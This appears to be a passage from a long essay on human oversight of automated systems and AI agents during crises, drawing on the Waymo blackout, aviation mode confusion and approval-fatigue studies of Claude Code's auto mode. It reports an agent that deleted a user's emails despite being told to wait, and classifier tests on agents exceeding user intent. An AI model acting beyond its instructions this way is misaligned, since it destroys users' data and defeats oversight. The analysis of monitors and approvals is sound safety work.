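A simple queue illustrates what the alternatives to loosening can do. Suppose remote reviewers can clear 20 requests a minute and normally receive 8. A blackout then raises demand to 60 a minute. The backlog grows by 40 a minute, so after 30 minutes 1,200 requests are waiting. If the reviewers answer them in order, a new request waits an hour.

The company now has several options. It can bring in more reviewers or rank the requests so that urgent ones go first. It can stop requiring approval for one class of request, or it can stop the service. To compare these, assume that a tenth of the requests are urgent, for instance because a car is blocking a fire engine, and that 45 of the 60 arriving each minute are confirmations at dark signals. Assume also that cars make no new requests once the service has stopped. If the company acts at minute 30, the situation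 at minute 60 is as follows:

| Response at minute 30 | Requests waiting at minute 60 | Wait for a request made at minute 60 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,400 | 2 hours |
| Double the reviewers | 1,800 | 45 minutes |
| Triple the reviewers | 1,200 | 20 minutes |
| Rank the requests | 2,400 | Almost none if urgent, nearly 3 hours if not |
| Drop dark-signal confirmations, including those already waiting | 150 | About 8 minutes |
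| Stop the service | 600 | No new requests; the backlog clears by minute 90 |

The numbers are invented, and a real fleet's backlog would level off sooner. A car waiting for an answer makes no new requests, so 829 cars could never build up a backlog of 1,200 requests.

Doubling the number of reviewers only slows the growth of the backlog, and no company can do it in a few minutes unless it has trained people on call. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the federal road-safety regulator, argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* that the government should ensure that operators have backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. She and Koopman want extra permit requirements for large fleets. Their proposals would help in the next blackout only if companies recruit and train the extra staff beforehand.

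Ranking requests changes who waits but does not shorten the backlog. In the example, it almost eliminates the wait for urgent requests and lengthens the wait for all others, and it keeps working as long as fewer than 20 urgent requests arrive each minute. When one of the cars is blocking an ambulance, a quick answer to that car's request may be most of what anyone needs. Smith suspects that the industry manages such queues badly, and thinks that poor ranking and assignment could make delays spiral beyond what the staff shortage would cause. Waymo's cars also blocked one another, so a reviewer who answers requests one at a time may release a car that cannot move because the one in front is still waiting. After the blackout, Waymo told the city that it had created a triage-type system for operational problems.

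Dropping the dark-signal confirmations shortens the wait more than any other option except stopping the service. It is also the only option in the table that lets cars act without a check they would otherwise have had, and the table does not show the added risk. At 45 crossings a minute, cars would make 2,700 an hour without human review. If reviewers would have refused one in 500 of those, about five cars an hour would cross when they should have waited, rising to 54 if reviewers would have refused one in 50.

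When a company stops its service, people lose rides and the cars still need to go somewhere. Sam Cooper, who manages incident response at Waymo, told the March hearing that the company did not immediately cancel trips in progress because its protocol is to get riders to their destinations. That concern is reasonable, but a company can refuse new trips while it finishes existing ones. It can also stop service in only one area. New rules described in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* bar driverless cars from designated zones during an incident and require any car already inside to leave.

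All of these responses work better early. If the company in the example stopped the service at minute 10, 400 requests would be waiting, and the reviewers would clear them in 20 minutes. At minute 55, about how long Waymo took from the surge to the suspension, 2,200 requests would be waiting, and clearing them would take almost two hours. Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. Such an alert gives a company more time to respond without removing any check, so the premise that no safer way exists was probably false in December, at least for a company that had prepared.

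### YouTube in spring 2020

Unlike Waymo, which ran short of reviewers because demand jumped, YouTube ran short because the Covid-19 pandemic sent its reviewers home. In March 2020, it announced that it would temporarily rely more on automated systems, which would remove some videos without the human review that normally comes first. It warned creators to expect more removals, including of videos that broke no rules.

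YouTube reported removing about 11.4 million videos from April to June 2020, up from about 6.1 million in the previous three months. Creators appealed roughly 320,000 of the removals, around twice as many as before, and YouTube reinstated half of the appealed videos, up from a quarter.

The Waymo case lacks figures like these. Reinstated videos made up about 1.4 percent of removals, up from about 0.7 percent in the previous quarter. Removals also nearly doubled, so the number of known mistakes roughly quadrupled. The 1.4 percent is a minimum for the error rate, because some creators with a good case will not have appealed. But the figures don't mean that half of all removals were wrong, because fewer than 3 percent were appealed, and creators presumably appealed the most doubtful ones.

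YouTube explained in August 2020 that, with fewer reviewers, it had to risk removing either too little or too much, and it chose to risk removing too much. For violent extremism and child safety, it knowingly accepted lower accuracy to catch more harmful videos. Whether a system "acts acceptably" without approval therefore depends partly on which errors its owner minds most, and a creator who lost a month's income to a wrongful removal might have disagreed with YouTube's choice.

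The company also made its mistakes easier to repair. It said that it would generally not issue strikes, the penalties that can cost a creator their channel, for videos removed without human review, and it put extra staff on appeals. YouTube had loosened the check before removal and strengthened the one afterwards. This works for removed videos, which can be restored, but not for harm that can't be undone, such as a collision.

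By September 2020 YouTube was returning more moderation work to people. Neal Mohan, then its chief product officer, told the *Financial Times* that human reviewers made the more nuanced judgements better than the machines did. Removals fell to about 7.9 million in the July to September quarter. The reinstatement rate had given YouTube an ongoing measure of the mistakes made under looser oversight, and so a reason to tighten it again. The payment shop would need a similar measure, such as the number of the agent's unapproved commands that engineers later reversed.

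### The case against

Opponents of loosening oversight in a crisis argue that a crisis makes the system less reliable, makes its mistakes more harmful and leaves people less time to notice them. They can still accept that approvals cause harmful delays.

In *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, Sharma and Pursiainen (2026) argue that AI in power grids, transport and other critical infrastructure may be less reliable in a crisis. Designers build these systems to handle the kinds of variation found in past data, but a crisis often consists of failures that trigger other failures, in combinations that no data set contains. A system may then do nothing, repeat an earlier response that no longer fits, or behave erratically.

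Sharma and Pursiainen therefore assign oversight levels in nearly the opposite way to the colleague. They would let a system run by itself in routine operation and in emergencies too fast for people to handle, such as balancing the load on a power grid within milliseconds. They would require human approval before each high-consequence step in restoring a service. In an unexpected crisis, they want the AI to act only within goals and limits that people set. Their scheme is a proposal based on crisis-management research and technical standards, not on trials.

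The third premise can be demanding. Suppose the outage costs the shop $1,000 a minute. Of the agent's thirty steps, twenty only read logs and ten change something, and a bad change that nobody stops costs $500,000 because it corrupts customers' payment records. Assume the engineer would catch every bad change if asked. Switching off all approvals saves 60 minutes, or $60,000, and is worth it if fewer than about 1 in 80 changes are bad.

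But 40 of those minutes come from the log-reading steps. Dropping the other ten approvals saves only the last $20,000, which is worth it only if fewer than 1 in 250 changes are bad. To be 95 percent confident of that from experience alone, the shop would need about 750 changes in a row under similar conditions without a bad one. Few companies have had enough outages to make that many changes. If the worst plausible change cost only $20,000, however, an error rate of 1 in 10 would be tolerable.

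Automated decisions can also cause many cars to make the same mistake at once. A tired remote worker who misjudges an intersection endangers one car, while an instruction to a whole fleet applies the same assumption at every intersection in the region. If Waymo marked an area as blacked out after some traffic signals there had come back on, many cars could receive outdated information. The effect would depend on how much weight the cars give to the marking compared with what their cameras show.

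A sudden rise in requests for approval is also often an early sign that conditions have changed, and Waymo based its new alert on this. Once cars in a marked region stop sending requests about dark signals, the company can no longer use those requests to detect other problems at the same intersections. A deployer that drops a class of request would do well to keep logging when the system would have made one.

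Another objection is that a company that can loosen oversight whenever its reviewers fall behind has less reason to pay for spare reviewers between crises. San Francisco's supervisors pressed Waymo about spare staff at a hearing in March. Bilal Mahmood, a co-sponsor of the hearing, wanted the company to be able to call on a much larger workforce in emergencies. Waymo declined to disclose its ratio of remote operators to cars or when it would increase its capacity, according to SFCTA.

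These objections are serious, but several of them also count against leaving the setting alone. Sharma and Pursiainen point out that stress, information overload and bias degrade human judgement in a crisis too. A reviewer with 1,200 requests waiting is unlikely to check each one as carefully as when few are waiting. The tight setting can also be outside tested conditions. Waymo had seen its confirmation step work only in small outages, never with a third of the city without power, so by 5 p.m. on 20 December it had no tested level to fall back on. Koopman told Insurance Journal that regulators should now demand proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake, when streets might be blocked and far more ambulances would need to get through. Smith adds that if a disaster took down the wireless networks, the cars would have no remote assistance at any oversight level.

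## Mode confusion: when people are wrong about the current oversight level

The arguments for and against loosening oversight assume that the engineer and the colleague know the current oversight level, but they may be wrong about it. For instance, Claude Code now starts most interactive sessions in auto mode, and an engineer who learned to use it when sessions started in Manual may still expect a prompt before every edit.

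*Mode confusion* is a false belief about which mode a system is in, or about what that mode does. A *mode error* is an action that suits one mode but is taken while the system is in another. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, take this definition from the psychologist Donald Norman. An *automation surprise* occurs when an automated system behaves in a way its operator doesn't expect.

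Suppose the engineer believes the agent is in Manual mode when it is in auto. This is mode confusion, and it could last for hours without doing harm. The engineer then asks the agent to correct a configuration file, intending to read the change before approving it. That request is a mode error, because in auto mode the agent edits the file immediately. The surprise comes when the engineer finds the file already changed.

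*An Automated Method To Detect Potential Mode Confusions* (Rushby, Crow and Palmer, 1999) classifies mode confusion as a type of automation surprise. Separating the confusion from the surprise is useful because someone could still correct the mistake in the time between them. Surprises also have other causes, such as software faults.

### Why more modes cause more confusion

Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied how airline pilots use the flight management system, which can fly an aircraft automatically for most of a trip. It offers at least five ways to change altitude, so pilots can pick the best one for the situation. But they have to know what each does, how to switch between them and which one is active. Sarter and Woods argue that this extra work tends to fall in the busiest parts of a flight.

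Early research on mode errors studied simple devices such as word processors, which changed mode only when the user changed it. A user who was confused about the mode did no harm until they typed something. An autopilot also changes mode by itself, for example when the aircraft reaches a target altitude or when the pilot's settings would make it fly dangerously slowly. Pilots can therefore make an error by doing nothing, if they miss a mode change they should have countered.

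The same input can also have different effects at different times. Sarter and Woods describe a crash at Bangalore in which a pilot selected a lower altitude. Because the aircraft was within 200 feet of its previous target, this also switched the autopilot to a mode that put the engines at idle. The crew discovered the change ten seconds before impact, too late to recover.

To test pilots' understanding, Sarter and Woods had 20 airline pilots each fly a simulated one-hour trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco in a Boeing 737-300 trainer. Fourteen had experience of automated cockpits, about 1,000 hours on average, and six were finishing their training. The researchers designed the flight around problems that had come up in their earlier surveys and observations. Fewer than six pilots had difficulty with any of the main routine tasks, such as changing the route, but most struggled with less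 usual ones:

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Explain how to abort a take-off at 40 knots | 4 of 20 immediately gave the right procedure |
| Explain how to leave the automatic approach mode | 7 knew no method, and 7 more mixed methods that work with ones that don't |
| Predict the two main mode indications during take-off | 5 of 20 named both |
| State the altitude at which the mode for abandoning a landing becomes available | 5 of 20 knew it |

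In the aborted take-off, the automatic throttle keeps pushing the engines towards take-off power below 64 knots. If pilots pull the throttles back without disconnecting it, the throttles move forward again. Sixteen pilots did not disconnect it, and only three of them recognised the omission when asked about it directly. One of the four who did disconnect it could not explain why the step was necessary.

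These figures don't measure how often pilots make mistakes in ordinary flying. The pilots described the aborted take-off rather than performing it, and the researchers chose situations that would expose misunderstandings. Experience helped with some tasks. Five of the six trainees at least once entered a new target without activating a mode to pursue it, compared with two of the fourteen experienced pilots. But experienced pilots still had gaps in their knowledge that years of routine flights had never revealed. One participant said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." An engineer who has used an agent for months of routine work may have similar gaps when an outage starts.

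Sarter and Woods also simulated the loss of the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking at the right instrument, because the only sign was that some indicators had disappeared. An agent in a looser mode than its user believes gives a similarly weak sign, the absence of an approval prompt.

### The Strasbourg crash

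On the night of 20 January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 hit a mountain while approaching Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. Pilots could set the autopilot's descent as an angle or a rate, using the same knob and display window for both, and pressing the knob switched between the two. According to *Airbus A320-111*, a summary by the US Federal Aviation Administration, "-3.3" in the window meant an angle of 3.3 degrees, while "-33" meant a descent rate of 3,300 feet per minute.

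The captain had told the first officer that the approach required an angle of 3.3 degrees, which at normal approach speed means descending about 800 feet per minute. The French Commission of Investigation's *Facts Established by the Investigation* (1993) records that the aircraft instead settled at 3,300 feet per minute. In 45 seconds, an aircraft loses 600 feet at the required rate and almost 2,500 feet at 3,300 feet per minute. The aircraft started down from 5,000 feet and struck the mountain at 2,620 feet about 45 seconds later.

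The investigators could not prove that the crew had confused the modes. They considered it quite probable that the crew had forgotten to switch from vertical speed to angle, tried to switch and failed, or set the wrong number. They thought a fault in the control unit was very unlikely, but could not rule out a failed button or a corrupted value. The match between the briefed 3.3 and the flown 3,300 is strong circumstantial evidence for confusion, because an unrelated fault would have had to produce the same digits.

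Mode confusion was only part of the reason nobody caught the descent. The crew had switched to this approach late to avoid a delay, and both pilots were concentrating on lining up with the runway. They communicated poorly and had only 162 and 61 hours on this type of aircraft. Air Inter had not fitted its A320s with a ground proximity warning system.

The cockpit displayed the active mode throughout, close to the number. European certification rules already required such an indication and did not accept a button's position as a substitute. The Commission of Investigation's *Recommendations Relating to the Ergonomics of the Aircraft-Crew Interface* (1993) concluded that the indication was inadequate, because a crew could glance at the small letters and numbers and misunderstand what the autopilot was doing. After the crash, Airbus changed the display to show vertical speed in full, as "-3300",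 which pilots are unlikely to mistake for an angle.

### The Patriot shootdown

The American Patriot air-defence system has two main modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorises it (roughly level 5 on the Sheridan–Verplank scale). In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it (roughly level 6). In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who worked on Patriot for over 35 years, explains how a misunderstanding about automatic mode contributed to the death of an American pilot.

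During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a Patriot unit shot down a British Tornado, killing both crew members. Commanders then wanted a second look before the system fired at anything else. They left it in automatic mode but had units put their launchers on standby, which kept the launchers from firing. The second look therefore depended on the launchers staying on standby, because the mode still allowed the system to fire without authorisation.

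On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion level gave the order, "Bring your launchers to ready." Hawley believes the director only wanted to prepare to fire, which is what the order would have done in semi-automatic mode. But the units were in automatic mode, so making a launcher ready allowed it to fire at the track, and the first available launcher did. The interceptor found no missile and homed in on a Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. According to Hawley, the director either did not know that the units were in automatic mode or, under pressure, forgot what the order would do.

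The military's public account is different. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) describes a summary released by US Central Command, which ran the campaign. According to the summary, two batteries and the command centre all mistook the aircraft for a missile and grew more confident because their reports agreed. The centre then ordered the launch of two missiles. If that order was deliberate, the operators were wrong about the target but not about the mode.

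The two accounts may describe the same order, since "bring your launchers to ready" could easily become an order to fire in a later summary. But they also differ on whether the first error was a false track or a misidentified aircraft. Hawley had warned the Army about automatic mode since 1992, so his interpretation fits a view he already held, although he knew the system unusually well. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, noted that investigators of such incidents often lacked the data to establish exact causes.

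Its figures do show why automatic mode suited this war badly. Allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in 30 days, while Patriot units engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles. The two mistaken shootdowns amounted to only one per 20,500 sorties, but 18 percent of Patriot's eleven engagements in total. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles, the same two mistakes would have been about 0.2 percent of engagements. An operator could therefore know which mode was active and still misjudge how safe it was.

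### Comparing a system with its operator's mental model

Designers can look for mode confusions before an accident happens. Rushby and colleagues do this by comparing two *state machines*, which list the states a system can be in and the events that move it between them. One describes the actual system, and the other describes the operator's *mental model*, which is what a typical operator believes about the system. An analyst can often work out the mental model from training manuals.

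One example comes from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew simulated missions. One crew was climbing to 5,000 feet and had armed the autopilot to stop there. As the aircraft came close, the autopilot automatically switched to a levelling-off mode and disarmed the original limit. A pilot could reasonably believe that the limit stays in force until the aircraft reaches the altitude or the pilot cancels it. A tenth of a second after the switch, the captain adjusted the climb rate. This cancelled the levelling-off mode too, so the autopilot would no longer stop the climb. The captain noticed at 5,000 feet, said "Oops, it didn't arm", and levelled off at about 5,500.

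The method has three steps:

1. Write down the actual system and the mental model as state machines.
2. Match their states. Here, "limit armed" and "levelling off" both match the pilot's single idea of "the autopilot will stop at 5,000 feet".
3. Search every possible sequence of events for one after which the two no longer match.

A *model checker*, a program that searches all the states a system can reach, found this sequence in a fraction of a second. The researchers changed the design to remove the problem, but the program found another surprise in the new version, and a third after they changed it again. Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann developed a related method that also checks whether the display gives operators enough information to keep track of the system.

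The same method works on an invented agent with three modes. One key cycles it from manual to bypass to auto and back to manual. In manual, the agent asks before every change. In auto, a classifier checks its actions, and in bypass, nothing checks them. The engineer and the colleague share a session, and both know the order of the modes. Neither sees the other's key presses or looks at the display. Each decides to switch the agent from manual to auto, which takes two presses.

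| Event | Actual mode | Colleague believes | Engineer believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Manual | Manual | Manual |
| Colleague presses the key twice | Auto | Auto | Manual |
| Engineer presses the key twice | Bypass | Auto | Auto |

Both wanted auto, but the agent is now in a mode that neither chose. Asking each other would not reveal the mistake, because both believe it is in auto. The Patriot operators similarly became more confident because their reports agreed.

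The agent can be in any of three modes and the engineer can believe it is in any of the three, which makes nine combinations, and the two people's key presses can produce all of them. In three, the engineer is right. In another three, the agent is in a tighter mode than the engineer thinks, and an unexpected prompt or block will soon reveal the mistake. The last three are the dangerous ones, because the agent is in a looser mode than the engineer thinks and nothing interrupts the engineer, so the confusion can last until the agent does damage.

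### Traps in current agents

In Claude Code, Shift+Tab normally changes the mode. But when the agent has presented a plan and is waiting for an answer, Anthropic explains, Shift+Tab approves the plan and the agent starts editing. A user who wants to change the mode without approving the plan has to press Esc first.

The order of the modes can also lead to mistakes. If the user launched a terminal session with bypass enabled and auto mode is available, pressing the key repeatedly switches the session from Manual to accept edits, then plan, then bypass, then auto. A user who wants auto but presses the key three times instead of four ends up in bypass.

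Enabling bypass also changes what plan mode does. In a terminal session where bypass is available, Claude Code still instructs the agent not to edit before the user accepts a plan, but if the agent tries anyway, the edit goes ahead without a prompt. A user who reads "plan mode on" in the status bar knows the correct mode but overestimates the protection it gives.

Modes can also change without an obvious command. When auto mode pauses after repeated blocks, the user sees approval prompts, as in Manual, but approving one resumes auto mode. An engineer who takes over at that moment could easily think that the session is in Manual and that they are approving only one command. The meaning of a setting can also change without anyone touching it, as happened when Microsoft turned Azure SRE Agent's global mode from an upper limit into a fallback.

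Anthropic's documentation shows that its product has these traps, but not how often people fall into them. A study like Sarter and Woods's could measure this by putting engineers through simulated outages and asking them at intervals what the agent would do next. So far, the evidence of mode confusion among people who use AI agents is anecdotal, and the best-known case involves a safety researcher.

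### Summer Yue's inbox

Summer Yue is director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs. In February 2026, she was using OpenClaw, an AI agent running on a Mac mini, to manage her email. TechBriefly (2026) reported that she told it to suggest what to archive or delete in her main inbox, and added, "don't action until I tell you to". The agent began deleting emails anyway. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer.

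Yue attributed the failure to *context compaction*. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, so when a session grows too long, the agent's software replaces older material with a shorter version. Yue's instruction apparently disappeared when this happened. Claude Code users face the same risk with restrictions they state in conversation.

Unlike at Strasbourg, no setting was in the wrong position. Yue's approval requirement was a sentence in the agent's text, and it worked only while it remained there and the model followed it. She believed that the agent had to ask first, but at some point this stopped being true without any visible change. This was mode confusion in the broad sense of a false belief about the oversight level.

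Yue's earlier trials could not have revealed this failure. Goldman (2026) reported that the agent had worked for weeks in a test inbox and that Yue called her reliance on it a "rookie mistake". The real inbox was much larger. If compaction happens only after a certain amount of text, an agent can process a small inbox correctly a thousand times without reaching that point.

TechBriefly put the loss at over 200 emails, Goldman wrote that the agent deleted the entire inbox, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) describes only an attempt to delete emails, although all three rely on Yue's own account. The cause is also uncertain. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes her as saying that she had already removed all the "be proactive" instructions she could find, might have missed one, and had not figured that part out.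 A record of the text the model received just before the first deletion would show whether her instruction was missing or the model disregarded it.

### Why a crisis makes confusion likelier

Woods and Sarter (1998) describe an *escalation principle* in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*. The more trouble a system is in, and the faster events move, the more its operators have to monitor, work out and tell each other. If the automation also takes effort to understand, that effort adds to this work when operators have the least attention to spare. They found that automation is most likely to surprise people when it acts without an immediate command, its users have gaps in their understanding of it, and it gives weak feedback about what it is doing.

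An outage can produce all of these conditions. The agent takes many steps between messages from the engineer, some of them using functions the engineer has never seen in operation. Alarms and messages from managers can draw the engineer's attention away from the status bar, and compaction may remove a restriction the engineer stated in the first few minutes.

More people also become involved. Sarter and Woods point out that a system is harder to keep track of when others can change it without everyone's consent, because the effect of the next input may depend on what somebody else did earlier. A shift change plausibly has the same effect, though this is an inference, since no handover between shifts contributed to Strasbourg, the Patriot shootdown or Yue's case. The engineer who arrives at midnight can see the current mode, but not why it was chosen, which restrictions the previous engineer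 stated or whether auto mode is only paused.

Crises also lead people to combine settings in new ways. The Patriot commanders' use of standby was a sensible attempt to tighten oversight after the first shootdown, but it gave the word "ready" a new and dangerous consequence. An engineer could create a similar danger by disconnecting an agent from the production servers but leaving it in bypass mode. The agent can't harm the servers while it is disconnected, but a second engineer who restores the connection to look at a log would also let the agent change anything it can reach. Switching the agent to manual before disconnecting it would avoid this.

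Woods and Sarter found that flight crews generally discovered their misunderstanding from the aircraft's behaviour rather than from the displays. By then they might have too little time to recover. The crew at Strasbourg had about 45 seconds. An AI agent can delete a database in less time than it takes someone to read the status bar, so the first visible sign of the confusion may be damage that nobody can undo.

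### Remedies

The invented agent with one key and three modes allows a rough comparison of the remedies. Suppose again that both people independently try to select auto:

| Change to the design | Result | Confusion that remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| None | Bypass, while both believe auto | All six mismatches |
| A separate command for each mode | Auto, as both believe | One person may not know about the other's latest change |
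| An announcement of every change to both people | Auto, because the engineer learns that the colleague has already selected it | Someone may miss the announcement |
| No bypass mode | Manual, while both believe auto | One person may believe manual while the agent is in auto |

Separate commands look like the easiest improvement, because the result no longer depends on the starting mode. Removing bypass still leaves a mismatch between the actual mode and the one people believe is active, but this is harmless here because they will notice it at the next approval prompt.

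A permanent display of the mode would prevent every mismatch in the example if people always read it correctly, but Strasbourg is evidence that they don't. Claude Code's status bar shows the mode in words, but it puts the same double-arrow symbol in front of "don't ask", which refuses unapproved actions, and "bypass permissions", which runs them. A better display would show the consequence, as Airbus's "-3300" did. For an agent, this could be a line such as "Changes to production will run without asking", placed where the engineer types the next request. The line would have to reflect the agent's actual permissions and rules, because the mode name alone would not establish that the line was true.

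Sarter and Woods suggest announcing changes by sound or touch, because operators' eyes are often busy. But an outage already produces many alarms, and people who hear too many tend to ignore them, so designers could reasonably limit audible announcements to changes that loosen oversight and changes that nobody present has commanded. Sarter and Woods also propose a display of recent and predicted changes, which would help someone who joins partway through.

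Announcements also have to reach the right person. The first time a terminal session starts in auto mode, Claude Code shows a notice that sessions now start in this mode. It does not repeat the notice, so someone who later takes over that computer will not see it.

Fewer modes would leave people with less to learn and track. Sarter and Woods recommend reducing the number where possible, though they recognise that customers ask for options. Pilots already limit themselves to a few modes they know well. But a design can have too few. Hawley's main complaint about Patriot's automatic mode was that it was nearly all-or-nothing and gave operators few points at which to influence a decision. If an agent had only manual and bypass modes, engineers would rarely confuse them, but any engineer who found manual too slow would have to give up every check. It is better to remove modes that people seldom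 need and that are dangerous to enter by accident.

Training helps too, as long as it includes unusual situations. In the debriefing after Sarter and Woods's experiment, 15 percent of the pilots could describe what the automatic throttle does during take-off, but they had not applied this knowledge when asked how to abort a take-off. Likewise, an engineer who has read about compaction may not think of it during an outage at night. Rehearsing an outage in which the agent's mode changes unexpectedly would prepare engineers better than more documentation.

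Providers could also run a model checker on the mode controls before each release, as Rushby and colleagues did with the autopilot. The method suits modes, keys and fallbacks because they are ordinary program logic. It would not help with a restriction written as a sentence, like Yue's, because listing states can't show whether a language model will follow the sentence or whether a summary will preserve it. A deny rule avoids this problem because it is also program logic.

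## How much protection human approval gives

An engineer who knows that the agent is in Manual mode may still overestimate how much this helps. An approval prompt stops a bad command only if the person reading it says no. The protection the shop would lose by switching approvals off therefore depends on how often the engineer would reject a bad command, and on whether anything else would check the commands instead.

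### Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment that tested human approval and auto mode's classifier on the same dangerous commands. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did not run anything dangerous.

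The testers rejected 143 of the commands, or 13.6 percent, and auto mode blocked 937, or 89 percent. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved, while testers rejected only 6 that auto mode allowed. The other combinations follow by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
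| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Together, the testers and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, only 6 more than auto mode alone. The testers caught about 15 percent of the commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5 percent of those it missed. The commands that auto mode missed were apparently harder for people to recognise too, so reviewers like these would be a poor backup for it.

The testers also did worse in longer sessions. They caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that came early and about 5 percent of those that came after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's catch rate stayed flat. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Testers who click through prompts quickly may reach the fiftieth sooner, which could explain some of the drop.

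### Approval fatigue

People who have to approve many requests tend to stop paying close attention to them, which is called *approval fatigue*. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approve 97 percent of permission prompts. That figure alone is weak evidence of fatigue, since a perfect reviewer would approve just as many if 97 percent of the commands were fine. But the same users reject 39 percent of the plans that the agent presents before starting work, which suggests that they read the plans and have opinions about them. The 39 percent does not measure how well they spot danger, because people reject plans for many reasons, such as preferring another approach.

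A plan is also easier to assess than a command. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had set the agent to run without asking for approval. In 31, the approval prompt gave the user too little information, because it showed the command but not its effect on the files. A prompt to run a setup script, for example, looks routine whatever the script contains. The reports cover only cases in which something went wrong, so they can't show how often review works.

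Many users avoid approval prompts. According to Anthropic, 62 percent have at some point used bypass mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start in bypass mode. A deployer that requires approval for everything may therefore get less oversight than one that asks less often.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited. It compares a guard that refers five actions a day to a person with one that refers five hundred. Referring more actions can make the system less safe, because the routine requests use up the attention that the person needs for the one dangerous request. On this view, approving the agent's twenty log-reading steps makes the engineer worse at judging the ten steps that change something, so dropping those twenty approvals would improve safety as well as save time.

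Approval fatigue also weakens the usual evidence for loosening oversight. Microsoft advises teams to loosen it for triggers whose proposals they always approve. But *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) points out that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than from growing trust. Suppose 2 percent of an agent's proposals are bad and the team never rejects a good one. A team that catches every bad proposal has a 13 percent chance of approving 100 proposals in a row, while a team that catches only 13.6 percent of the bad ones has a 76 percent chance. A deployer could get better evidence by checking a sample of approved actions afterwards, or by occasionally inserting a harmless fake proposal, as Anthropic did.

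### Whether the result applies to an engineer in an outage

The testers weren't working on their own projects, so a bad command wouldn't have harmed them. An engineer whose shop is losing sales has more reason to read a command that could delete customer records, but also more reason to hurry. The experiment can't show which matters more.

Anthropic also ran the study on its own product and benefits if people trust auto mode. Its business case is that users get more done without interruptions. The vendor recorded the answers, which gives some protection against bias, but the results depend heavily on which dangerous commands were chosen, and "clearly dangerous" ones are presumably the easiest for a classifier to catch. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) accepted that constant confirmations don't produce safe behaviour, but noted that auto mode would still have let through 11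 percent of the commands.

Anthropic's second comparison used real sessions from May and June 2026 that the company's safety pipeline had flagged for review. All came from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had requested it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, occurred in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode.

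These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. For example, if the pipeline flagged 159 manual sessions and 417 auto sessions, 10 seriously harmful sessions in each mode would give shares of 6.3 and 2.4 percent. Anthropic did not give the number of flagged sessions in each mode. Users also chose their own modes, and may have chosen manual approval for riskier work. Some of the harm in "manual" sessions may have come from commands that nobody reviewed, because 48 percent of users had allow rules broad enough to let almost any command through.

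The most important limitation is that both comparisons are with people's usual behaviour rather than with careful review. Anthropic was more cautious in an earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, where it called auto mode a substantial improvement on having no checks but "arguably a regression" for someone who approves every action carefully.

People can do much better than 13.6 percent in other conditions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised a simulated assistant through one day of email, travel and shopping. Of its 18 actions, 7 went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. Participants who decided on each action individually blocked about 60 percent of those 7.

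Reviewers in Yan's study worked under favourable conditions. The sessions averaged about 11 minutes, each prompt described the action in plain language, and more than a third of the actions were bad. Reviewers who keep finding problems have a reason to keep looking, whereas Anthropic's testers had to find a single dangerous command among many harmless ones. Refusal rates in Yan's study also varied with the action. About 80 percent of participants refused to let the assistant post publicly that the user was travelling, but only 12 percent refused an unrequested call to the airport, which many may have thought helpful.

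In a second group, a model approved some actions itself and referred the rest, including all seven bad ones, to the participant. This cut the prompts from 18 to 10, but participants blocked 54 percent of the bad actions, so there was no sign that fewer prompts made them more alert, though 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone. A third group set rules in advance for types of action such as spending or deleting. They chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved most of the bad actions when the assistant asked, and blocked only about 40 percent overall. All three groups gave high ratings for how much control they felt, so an engineer's sense of control is weak evidence that the approvals are working.

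An approval is worth much less if the engineer misses most bad changes. The earlier estimate assumed that the engineer would catch every bad change, and found that the last ten approvals in the outage are worth dropping if fewer than 1 in 250 changes are bad. If the engineer caught only 13.6 percent of bad changes, the threshold would be about 1 in 34.

### Other tests of auto mode

The 89 percent figure also depends on the test. Anthropic had earlier tested the classifier on 52 real cases in which an agent went beyond what its user wanted, and it missed 17 percent of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

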